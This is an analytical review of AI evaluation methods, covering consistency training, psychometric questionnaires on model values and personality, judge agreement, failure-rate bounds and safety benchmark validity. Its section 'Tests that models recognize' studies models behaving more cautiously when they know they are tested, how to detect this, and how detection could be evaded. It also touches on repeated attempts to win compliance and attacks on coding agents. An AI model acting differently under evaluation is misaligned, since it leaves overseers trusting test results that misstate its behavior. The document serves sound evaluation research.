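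Suppose that an agent's failures on each task are all the same, and that it always gives its most common answer. Agent B, which solves each task with a probability of 0.6, would then solve every task, while an agent with a probability of 0.4 would solve none. An ordinary model has some questions on each side of one half, so its accuracy would move to about what a majority vote over many runs gives. Haldar and Hockenmaier gained between one and three percentage points by voting over three runs of a model judge, which suggests the size of the improvement. Errors that the model already makes most of the time would occur every time.

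The training also removes the signal it relies on. Before training, disagreement between runs shows where the model's answers are uncertain. Afterward, the runs agree on every question, so an evaluator can't detect the remaining errors by repeating the questions.

Rules that connect different questions ought to be harder to satisfy by simply repeating an answer, and Paleka and colleagues tried to use such rules to improve forecasts without retraining the model. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model several related questions, finds inconsistencies in its probabilities, and replaces those probabilities with the prices that would result if a trader bet against them. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks that the system had corrected for, but no better on other checks. They also weren't more accurate, even though less consistent models had tended to forecast worse. This is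 what one would expect if inconsistency results from poor knowledge or reasoning, which adjusting the probabilities doesn't fix.

Training might do better than this kind of patching because, as Oesterheld hopes, a model could learn to think more carefully to keep its answers consistent. His prompt experiment is a crude version of such training, since a developer could try many prompts and keep the one that produces the most consistent answers. With a correlation of 0.24, a prompt whose answers are one standard deviation more consistent than average would be expected to have a loss only about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than average.

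A trained model might also learn easier ways to score well. Oesterheld divides by the variance of all the scores so that a judge can't do well by giving constant answers, but he points out that this rewards a judge for increasing its variance. A judge that gave only scores of 0 and 1 would have a large variance and might, if anything, more easily give two versions of a critique the same score. It would also no longer distinguish a fair critique from a good one.

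Rabanser and colleagues point out another drawback: rewarding consistency during training may discourage the exploration a model needs to discover better strategies. In the blog post, they suggest that agents could explore different approaches during development and then follow one fixed plan once deployed. Someone would still have to check that the plan is good. Anyone who trains for consistency should therefore keep some consistency checks of a different kind out of the training, to see whether the improvement carries over, along with a set of questions with known answers.

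## Testing whether questionnaire answers show a stable trait

Questionnaires about attitudes, values and personality have no answer key. Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for agreeing with "Women are too easily offended", so psychologists judge such a questionnaire by what its scores predict. Two kinds of evidence matter most here:

- *Convergent validity* is the degree to which a score correlates with scores on related tests. People who score high for sexism also tend to score high for racism, so good tests of the two should correlate.
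- *Ecological validity* is the degree to which a score matches behavior in real tasks. In studies of people, high sexism scores go with harsher evaluations of female job applicants.

Convergent validity is the weaker evidence, because two questionnaires can share a fault. A model trained to reject prejudiced statements would get low scores on both the sexism test and the racism test, regardless of how it treated women or Black people in other tasks.

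### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checked both kinds of validity for three established questionnaires: 22 items on sexism, 8 on racism and 30 on moral values. The first version, from October 2025, covered 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a later version covers 17 models. The researchers asked each item in a separate call at the model's default temperature and repeated everything with five seeds.

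They then changed the items in three ways. They reworded them with GPT-5 and corrected the results by hand, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced "Your answer:" with "Your answer?". Consistency was the share of answers that stayed the same. These are the averages over the 13 models in the first version:

| Change | Sexism | Morality | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
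| Rewording | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Reversed options | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Rewording the questions changed about as many answers as reversing the options did. Jung and colleagues call the changes from rewording acceptable, because people also change their answers when a question is reworded. They call the changes from reversing the options a serious problem, because earlier research suggests that this hardly affects people.

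To get a human baseline for rewording, they gave both versions of every item to 144 American adults. A model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among those people. This standard is lenient, because only about one person in 290 would fall below it if human consistency followed a normal distribution. Even so, two small Gemma models failed on the racism test with every seed.

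The averages also hide large differences between models. When the options were reversed, Qwen2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers on the sexism test and Qwen2.5 7B kept 19%. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B kept every answer after the change in punctuation and none after the reversal, as it would if it always chose the first option.

The later version reports three Spearman correlations across models as evidence of convergent validity. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism (the belief that women need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. All three have the sign expected from theory, and Jung and colleagues conclude that these relationships hold in language models. But with 17 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.49 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the three is. The 95% interval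 for the largest runs from about 0 to 0.78.

### Comparing the scores with behavior

Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a task that people might really give a model:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women. The researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "ambitious" for men and "warm" for women.
- For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to users who described themselves as white or Black. The score was the gap in the neighborhoods' prosperity, measured by seven indicators such as income and unemployment.
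- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral value the advice followed. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

If the questionnaires were valid, models with higher scores should have behaved in a more sexist, racist or moralistic way. Instead, the Spearman correlations were negative or weakly positive. Those for sexism and racism were negative, and Jung and colleagues describe them as moderate to strong in the first version of the paper and weak to strong in the later one. The models that rejected racist statements most firmly tended to show the largest racial gap in their recommendations.

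These correlations come from 12 models in the first version and 16 in the later one, which excludes Centaur because it didn't follow the task instructions well enough. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would take about 85 models. Several of the 16 also belong to the same family, so they provide less information than 16 unrelated models would. The study can therefore rule out a strong positive relationship where the observed correlation is clearly negative, but it can't show that the questionnaires have no predictive value.

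Differences in model size could explain a negative correlation, but random error in the answers could not, because it pulls correlations toward zero without reversing them. In the first version, the racial gap in recommendations was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 1.43 for the next, and 2.56 and 2.37 for the two largest. Jung and colleagues note that larger models within a family tended to show more bias in this task and less on the questionnaire. A very small model may recommend the same neighborhoods to everyone because the details of a request have little effect on its output, so a gap near zero is weak evidence that the model is fair.

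Pronouns also skew the measure of sexist language. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so it counts both "I recommend her" and "her work" in a letter about a woman, but only "I recommend him" in a letter about a man. Two letters that were identical except for the pronouns would therefore count as sexist. Suppose "her" makes up 5% of the words in a letter about a woman, "him" makes up 1% in a letter about a man, and the other words on the list make up 2% in both. The overall score, where 1 means no difference, would be about 1.29 without any stereotyping. The models' real scores were between 1.42 and 1.74, so pronouns may account for much of the apparent sexism.

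Sexism in the letters and racism in the recommendations weren't closely related to each other either, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.20 in the first version's results. A questionnaire score can't predict prejudiced behavior in general if models that show it in one task don't show it in another.

Jung and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. Direct questions about women or race can trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't, and asking a model to choose a number on a scale is unlike how people normally use these models. Both would make a questionnaire consistent but uninformative.

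### Items taken from real conversations

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, tried to avoid the second problem by building a questionnaire out of realistic exchanges. It measures the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, power, security and tradition. They built it in four steps:

1. They selected 104 questions from chatbot conversations, an advice column and an internet forum.
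2. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each, which made 520 items.
3. About 46 people per item rated how similar the response was to their own thoughts, and also filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values.
4. An item counted toward a value if the ratings and the value scores had a correlation of more than 0.3 in either direction, with p < 0.05.

A response counts as an item for benevolence if benevolent people tend to agree with it, whether or not it sounds benevolent. This matters because readers are poor at guessing which values a text appeals to. When Han and colleagues gave people samples from two earlier datasets, only 5% of the items from one and 10% from the other matched their original labels.

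They then had 44 models rate the items at temperature 0, and averaged each rating over six prompts, three of which reversed the options. Cronbach's alpha, which treats the items for each value as repeated measurements of that value, ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. All exceed the usual standard of 0.70, but this doesn't mean that a model answers the items alike. With about 55 items per value, an average correlation of only 0.05 between items is enough to give an alpha of 0.76. A general habit of agreeing can also raise alpha, unless the researcher removes it first.

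The validity evidence comes from human raters and is weaker than the strict selection suggests. Han and colleagues tested 5,200 combinations of an item and a value, and 549 passed. With 46 raters, chance alone produces a correlation beyond 0.3 about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 combinations could have passed without any real relationship. Han and colleagues say that 46 raters give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The chance is closer to 50%, because 0.3 is almost exactly the significance threshold for that many raters. Ratings from a new group would show which correlations replicate.

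Even items that measure a value in people may not measure it in language models. Han and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to prioritize particular values and measured its scores again. For several values, such as power and hedonism, the score for the target value rose most. But an instruction to prioritize benevolence raised the benevolence score by only 0.11, while the security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. It is also possible that GPT-4o followed the instruction but the items don't measure benevolence in a language model.

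### Personality scores under 250 question orders

The most pessimistic results come from Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and a 27-item one on darker traits such as narcissism. (The abstract gives 25 models and the methods section lists 29, some of which took part only in the experiments on reasoning.)

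In each of 250 runs, the models answered the questions one after another in a single conversation, in a random order. The temperature was 0 in most experiments, so nearly all the variation came from the order. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers to each question across runs. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

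Several changes that might have made the answers more stable did not. Models' answers varied more when they reasoned first. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions caused more variation than reordering them. The researchers also rewrote items that make little sense for software, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers to the rewritten questionnaires were about as unstable as answers to the originals.

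Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for "genuine behavioral consistency", but their figures don't support such a broad claim. A model that answered 4 in 90% of the runs and 3 in the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.3, and many people would call that fairly stable. A trait score averages about nine items, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if the items varied independently, although sharing a conversation probably makes their errors related. The study also measured questionnaire answers, and the stability of a model's self-description doesn't establish whether its behavior is stable.

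Stable scores also wouldn't show that the questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people. People's answers to Big Five questionnaires fall into five groups of related items, which is the main reason for speaking of five traits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models' answers don't reproduce this structure, so a model's "extraversion" score may be an average of largely unrelated items. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first ask whether the Big Five describe a language model at all, and then whether they capture differences between models.

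### Why the three results are compatible

Han and colleagues report high reliability, Jung and colleagues moderate reliability, and Tosato and colleagues persistent instability. They varied different things and summarized the results differently:

| Study | Items | What varied | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Responses to realistic requests | The items for one value | How well the items together separate 44 models |
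| Jung and colleagues | Statements about women, race and morality | Wording, option order and punctuation | The share of a model's answers that stay the same |
| Tosato and colleagues | Descriptions of personality | Question order, wording and reasoning | The spread of a model's answers to one question |

Alpha can be high even when single answers are unstable, because it describes a total over many items. It also rises with the differences between models, which may be large among 44 models of many sizes. Tosato and colleagues' standard deviation doesn't depend on other models. Han and colleagues also averaged over both option orders before any other calculation, which would cancel some of the instability that Jung and colleagues found. Jung and colleagues asked every item in a fresh call, which rules out the item-order effects that Tosato and colleagues measured.

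Results change again if researchers treat each model as a population. Jung and colleagues cite work by Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave models many different personas to play and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. That study measured differences between characters played by the same model. A test can measure those differences well without showing much about how the model behaves with no persona in the prompt.

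### Stable order between models and within a model

Psychologists who study whether values last measure two kinds of stability. *Rank-order stability* is the degree to which individuals keep their places relative to one another, for example whether the model that scores highest on tradition in one context also does so in another. *Ipsative stability* is the degree to which one individual keeps its values in the same order, for example benevolence above security above power. As shown earlier, either can be high when the other is low.

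Kovač and colleagues applied both measures to language models in *Stick to your role!* (2024), giving the models a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values after simulated conversations on different topics. The Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi. When the models played assigned characters, the characters' rank-order stability was low, and it fell further as the conversations grew longer. All these models are now obsolete, so the study is useful today for its method.

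Newer results are mixed. Didenko and colleagues ranked models in different roles, and the rankings agreed more than random ones would. But the STONIC comparison found almost no ipsative stability, meaning stability in the order of a model's own values, between a questionnaire and descriptions of situations. Models may therefore keep roughly the same order on a value under one method of measurement, while the order of each model's own values changes with the method.

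High ipsative stability can also reflect a ranking of values that most models share. In *Value Portrait*, most models rank benevolence, security and self-direction near the top and power, achievement and tradition near the bottom. If nearly every model has this profile, a model's profile in one context will match its own profile in another, but it will match other models' profiles about as well. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the correlation within each model across contexts with the correlation between different models, since only the amount by which the first exceeds the second is evidence of values particular to that model.

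### Whether a stable self-description predicts behavior

Researchers who find stable value rankings informative can point out that users ask models questions about values. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague gets an answer that favors some values over others, and it matters if that answer depends on the topic of the previous conversation. For this reason, Kovač and colleagues argue that it is worth comparing models on stability across contexts, as well as on knowledge and ability. Tosato and colleagues cite studies in which models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their behavior, so the gap that Jung and colleagues found may not be universal.

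A model's description of itself doesn't have to match its behavior. Developers train models on how to answer sensitive questions, and that training can fix the answers to a racism questionnaire without changing the model's housing recommendations. The self-description would then be stable, but it would reflect the training on that kind of question. People's self-descriptions are imperfect too, but psychologists have decades of evidence on which ones predict behavior. A high correlation in people doesn't show that a questionnaire predicts what a model will do, so each questionnaire needs separate evidence from models.

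Testing more models would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't remove the effect of model size and general ability, which influence both questionnaire answers and behavior. An experiment on a single model could remove that effect. Han and colleagues showed that instructions can greatly raise some of GPT-4o's value scores. If a researcher raised a score this way and then gave the same model practical tasks that never mention the value, a matching change in its behavior would be evidence that the score measures something beyond the questionnaire. The instruction would have to leave the model free to choose how to act, because a prompt that demands certain behavior would change the behavior regardless of what the questionnaire measured.

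## Deciding what a ranking result supports in a safety claim

Safety claims differ in how far they go beyond the test behind them. "Model A broke fewer rules than model B on this test" does little more than restate the scores, while "model A is safe to release" covers untested situations. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a *construct*, an abstract property such as trustworthiness. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Mistakes can have legal consequences, because Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk.

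Agreement between rankings directly supports only the narrowest of these common claims:

| Claim | Does agreement between rankings support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is safer than model B on this test | Yes, if the rankings also agree on models as close together as A and B | The size of the gap, its uncertainty, and a check for errors that the rankings share |
| The failure rate is below a fixed level | No | Repeated runs, an upper confidence limit, and a judge with known error rates |
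| A rare severe failure doesn't occur | No | Very many independent trials, which still give only an upper limit, and a deliberate search for the failure |
| The test measures safety and not something else | A little, if capability, overcaution or a shared scoring method can't explain the agreement | Comparisons with tests of those other things, and evidence that scores predict behavior outside the test |
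| The result will hold in use | No | Tests under the conditions of use, monitoring after release, and retests after changes |

### Four judges and twelve models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, give models tasks that come with about 20 written rules, roughly half about safety and half about helpful behavior. Their benchmark has 1,500 prompts in five settings, such as stories for children and health education. A model judge marks each rule as kept, broken or irrelevant. A response that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other response scores

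0.3 + 0.7 × (share of the relevant behavior rules it keeps)

To test whether the choice of judge mattered, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each scored the same 12 models. Kendall's W for the four rankings was 0.995, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings. This corresponds to an average rho of 0.993, the same as for two rankings of 12 models that differ only in the order of one neighboring pair. The order of the models therefore hardly depends on which of these judges the evaluator uses.

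The scores depend on the judge much more than the rankings do. Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B as judges of 33 models. Four of the top five models were the same with both judges, but Qwen3-32B's safety scores (the share of responses that break no safety rule) were about four points higher on average and eight points higher for some models. If a company required a safety score of at least 75%, nine models would pass with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 14 with Qwen3-32B.

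The W of 0.995 also doesn't show that the scores are right, because judges can share errors. To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues had people judge 1,200 responses against the rules, which took 24,720 verdicts. Cohen's kappa between people and GPT-4.1 was 0.86. This is high, but it measures agreement on single rules, and a response counts as unsafe if it breaks any one of about ten. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B disagreed on 4.4% of verdicts on single safety rules and on 13.1% of the resulting safety scores. GPT-4.1's agreement with people on whether a response is safe could also be weaker than their agreement on single rules.

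The ranking also depends on the scoring formula, and all four judges used the same one. STAIR, a small model trained to be safe, came second of the 33 models on safety but 19th on the combined score, because it often refuses to help. At the weight of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B beats the tiny Llama 3.2 1B by 54% to 38%, but it loses if the weight is 0.8 or more. Zhang and colleagues recommend weights between 0.2 and 0.5, but someone who cares mainly about safety could reasonably choose a higher weight.

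Ranking first doesn't mean a model is safe enough. GPT-5-chat led the 33 models and still broke at least one safety rule in 6.3% of its responses. GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately, did so in 3.2%. Whether 3.2% is acceptable depends on which rules it broke, since the rules cover content ranging from insulting language to instructions for explosives.

### Failure rates against a fixed limit

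As an earlier example showed, six models' failure rates can all rise tenfold without changing the ranking, so a claim that a failure rate is below some threshold has to rest on the rates themselves. Those rates can depend heavily on the judge. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing the judge raised the share of Gemini responses labeled as unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. The main difference between experimental conditions changed little, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but a claim that fewer than 10% of Gemini responses were unsafe would have been true with the first judge and false with the second.

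The two judges agreed almost perfectly on whether Gemini had refused (kappa 0.955), but much less on whether it had complied unsafely (0.471). For DeepSeek's responses, the kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.213. Refusals are presumably easier to recognize than harmful answers. Partly for this reason, the study made refusal its main outcome. That makes the labels more reliable, but a low refusal rate is weaker evidence of harm than a high rate of harmful answers would be.

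Technical errors can also lower every model's measured failure rate. The script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted a response as safe whenever the call to the judge failed, and didn't record how many calls failed. If calls fail equally often for every model, the ranking stays the same, but every model looks safer than it is.

An average score can also hide severe failures, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for organizations that have to compare models before a suitable labeled benchmark exists. One model plays the user, the tested model responds, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a safe outcome. The tool converts the average grade to a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose one model gets a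 4 in 95 of 100 scenarios and a 0 in the other five, while a second model gets a 3 in all of them. The first model scores 95 and the second 75, but only the first has critical failures. SimpleAudit therefore reports the rate of critical failures separately.

### Refusals that change between runs

A failure rate measured with one run per prompt can miss failures that occur only sometimes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

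| Model | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1.0 | All 20 settings | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Gemma was the most stable model and refused least often, while Qwen 3 refused most often and changed its label on the most requests. With four models this may be a coincidence, but it shows that ranking models by stability can produce a very different order from ranking them by refusals.

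Some of the changes came from the judge. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses under all five seeds at temperature 0, but the judge labeled nine of those sets inconsistently. Many other changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average share of requests with a change fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead lowered the share to 11.4%. Instability also varied by type of request. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B that used a different judge, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

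Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the most common label among three samples matches the most common label among all 20 about 95% of the time. This is reasonable for describing a model's usual behavior, but it isn't enough for a claim about failures. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 20 attempts, its usual label is "refusal", and three samples will miss the problem 86% of the time. A user who tries 20 times will succeed with a probability of 64%. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, and estimated that the median one would take only two attempts. (This describes the easier cases, because a request that rarely succeeds would often have no success in 20 runs and so drop out.)

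Repeated runs reveal more failures in agents too. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on coding agents four times each. On average, an attack compromised 46% of the combinations of task and agent software in a single run, and 55% at least once in four runs. If every combination had the same 46% chance of being compromised in each run, four runs would have raised the figure to 91%, so most combinations must be compromised either nearly always or hardly ever. But four runs without a compromise are still weak evidence that a particular combination is safe, because an attack that succeeds 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing in all four.

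Other work finds smaller changes when the settings stay the same. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), reruns at temperature 0 changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts, but the changes nearly canceled out, so the averages hardly moved. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the composition of a batch affects rounding. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found that batching changed the outcome for 0.51% of safety questions and 0.14% of capability questions. Even these small effects matter when a company claims a failure rate below 0.5%.

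Having the judge score the same responses again doesn't replace running the model again. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* ran four versions of a model twice at temperature 0. One version had a low rate of unsafe responses in one run, but not in the other run or in a larger evaluation. Judging the same responses again could not have revealed this, because it measures only the judge's consistency.

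### No failures in 300 trials

If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, which is close to the 3/*n* used earlier for a judge's errors, is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
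|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model with no failures in 300 trials could still fail almost 1% of the time, or nearly 10,000 times in a million similar uses.

A ranking doesn't change this limit. Suppose ten judges all rank the same model first out of 12 because it was the only one with no failures in 300 trials. Even if W were exactly 1, the limit on that model's failure rate would still be 1%, because having ten judges read the same 300 responses doesn't add any trials. A ranking also can't separate models that all had no failures. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 41% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, which would tie it with a model that never fails.

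The trials also have to be independent. Three runs of 100 prompts aren't equivalent to 300 different prompts, because a model that handles a prompt safely once will probably do so again. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under tighter restrictions to see whether any that had passed would now fail. None of the 281 solutions it could evaluate did. If these had been independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 1.1%, but they came from only 110 tasks. The study calculates that even 91 independent tasks without a failure would leave a limit of 3.24%, above the 3% threshold it had set. It couldn't evaluate another 31 solutions in its sample, and these may include the ones most likely to fail. It rightly concludes that its result gives no assurance of safety.

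For very rare failures, the necessary number of trials soon becomes impractical. Pan and colleagues, who adapt reliability engineering to AI, recommend accelerated tests, in which evaluators put a system under unusual stress to bring out rare, severe failures, for example by feeding an agent corrupted data or adversarial requests. Finding a failure disproves the claim that it doesn't occur, but if the test finds none, evaluators can't use that result to calculate a failure rate for ordinary use, because they deliberately chose unusual cases.

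### Whether the test measures safety

Two safety tests can rank models in the same order because both measure something other than safety. Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as tests of general capability do. A developer could then improve a model's safety score just by making the model more capable.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the combined score rises from 31% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 52% for the largest. The score for helpful behavior rises from 32% to 68%, while the safety score rises only from 56% to 69%. The combined score also rises with size among the four Llama models, even though the smallest has the highest safety score. So the ranking may largely reflect general ability, even though the judges agree almost perfectly. But size is only a rough stand-in for capability, and Zhang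 and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with a capability test.

Some safety benchmarks are designed so that more capable models tend to score worse. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Correct answers count as unsafe, so a model can get a good safety score because it knows little about the subject.

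The broadest evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, who analyzed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Like Choi and colleagues, they used item response theory, but here the hidden quality is a model's ability on a benchmark. Each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is the slope in the earlier formula and measures how sharply the question separates models. The researchers then looked for groups of benchmarks on which the same models did well. Three underlying factors accounted for 77% of the variance in ability, compared with 47% for a single factor:

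- *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, falls at the opposite end.
- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.77 and −0.67. Averaging all eight benchmarks would count strict refusal several times and then partly cancel it out.

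These negative correlations also limit how far capability can explain the scores. If two benchmarks correlate at −0.67, no third measure can correlate above √((1 − 0.67)/2), or about 0.41, with both. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard therefore can't both be mainly capability tests. The study didn't measure capability, so it can't show whether one of them is.

The names of the factors are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusals, but it grouped with TruthfulQA, possibly because of how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored the four benchmarks in the refusal group, text matching scored the two in the contextual-harm group, and smaller models trained for scoring handled the two in the truthfulness group. Each factor therefore corresponds to a different kind of scoring, which could explain part of the pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names summarize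 which benchmarks go together and aren't validated constructs. Scoring the same responses with several methods would help show how much of the grouping comes from the scoring.

A safety test can correlate highly with capability and still be valid, because capable models may really be safer in some respects. A better check is to compare models that are equally capable but differ in safety. Gautam and colleagues did this for SimpleAudit by pairing ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reasonably large judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time. SimpleAudit therefore responds to something other than capability, although the comparison covers only the part of safety that depends on refusing.

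### Recovering ranks and recovering scores

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether a short test can replace a long one, measuring separately how well it reproduces models' scores and their ranking. They used some of the models to choose 25 questions for each factor, then tried those questions on the remaining models. The errors seem to be on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.047 would be about five percentage points.

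| Factor | Score error, chosen questions | Score error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen questions | Rank correlation, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Truthfulness had the smallest error in scores but the worst rank correlation, probably because models differ less in truthfulness, so small errors are enough to change their order. Contextual harm had the largest error but a better rank correlation than truthfulness. A test can therefore be good at estimating scores and mediocre at ranking models, or vice versa. The short refusal test ranks models well, but its five-point error is too large to support a claim that a model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests.

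Spagliardi and colleagues report a more extreme example on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions. Six questions, chosen separately for each model, were enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. But six answers give very little information about a model's failure rate. Even if the questions were a random sample and all six responses were safe, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 39%.

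Rankings can still be informative when nearly every model scores well. On a set of 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses, compared with one for a score of 0.999. The abilities fitted by Spagliardi and colleagues spread such models far apart. However, the researchers classified every response only as safe or unsafe, so the abilities don't reflect how serious the failures were.

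### Tests that models recognize

A model that recognizes when it is being tested may behave one way in every test and another in ordinary use. Its test results could then be perfectly consistent, and every judge could agree on its rank, because all the evidence would come from tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this behavior. On 196 HarmBench questions, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69. If a model had handled a question with a discrimination of 1 safely half the time, this increase would raise the probability of a safe response to 84%. The experiment measures how much a model's score can change if it treats tests differently. It doesn't show how often models do so without being told to.

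The researchers tried to detect the altered behavior from the answers alone. Their main method looks for unlikely patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. It flagged 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious about only one type of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. When the model was cautious on every question, the method flagged only 35% of runs, because the model looked like a safer one. The method was also set to flag 10% of ordinary models, so if one model in 100 were hiding its behavior, most of the flagged models would be ordinary.

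Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. But this works only if the earlier estimate reflects normal behavior. If the model had recognized the earlier test too, both estimates would be too high and the comparison would reveal nothing. A model trained to evade these checks might also be harder to catch.

Evidence about how a model behaves in use therefore has to come from actual use or from tests that closely resemble it. Pan and colleagues argue that a safety claim of this kind needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under them. They also stress that incident reports need to include the number of uses. Three harmful responses in 1,000 conversations is a much higher rate than three in a million, but many public accounts of AI incidents omit this number.

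### Decisions that depend only on order

An organization choosing among several models may need only their ranking, provided that the best one also meets any absolute requirements. Gautam and colleagues designed SimpleAudit for this purpose and say explicitly that it supports comparisons under a fixed setup but doesn't certify a model for deployment. When they compared two models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, which was safer depended on the type of scenario and the risk measure. An agency should therefore rank the candidates on the scenarios it expects to face.

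A safety claim based on a ranking also needs enough runs to make the order reliable. In the validation of SimpleAudit, a single run of an unaltered model was on average 8.3 points away from the ten-run average. The average of nine runs was 0.9 points away, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough. But leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average. The 0.9 is therefore just 8.3 divided by nine, and it doesn't show that ten runs are enough. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a ten-run average is about 3.5 points. Two models would then have to differ by almost ten points to be statistically distinguishable, but some of the differences that SimpleAudit is meant to support are as small as five points.

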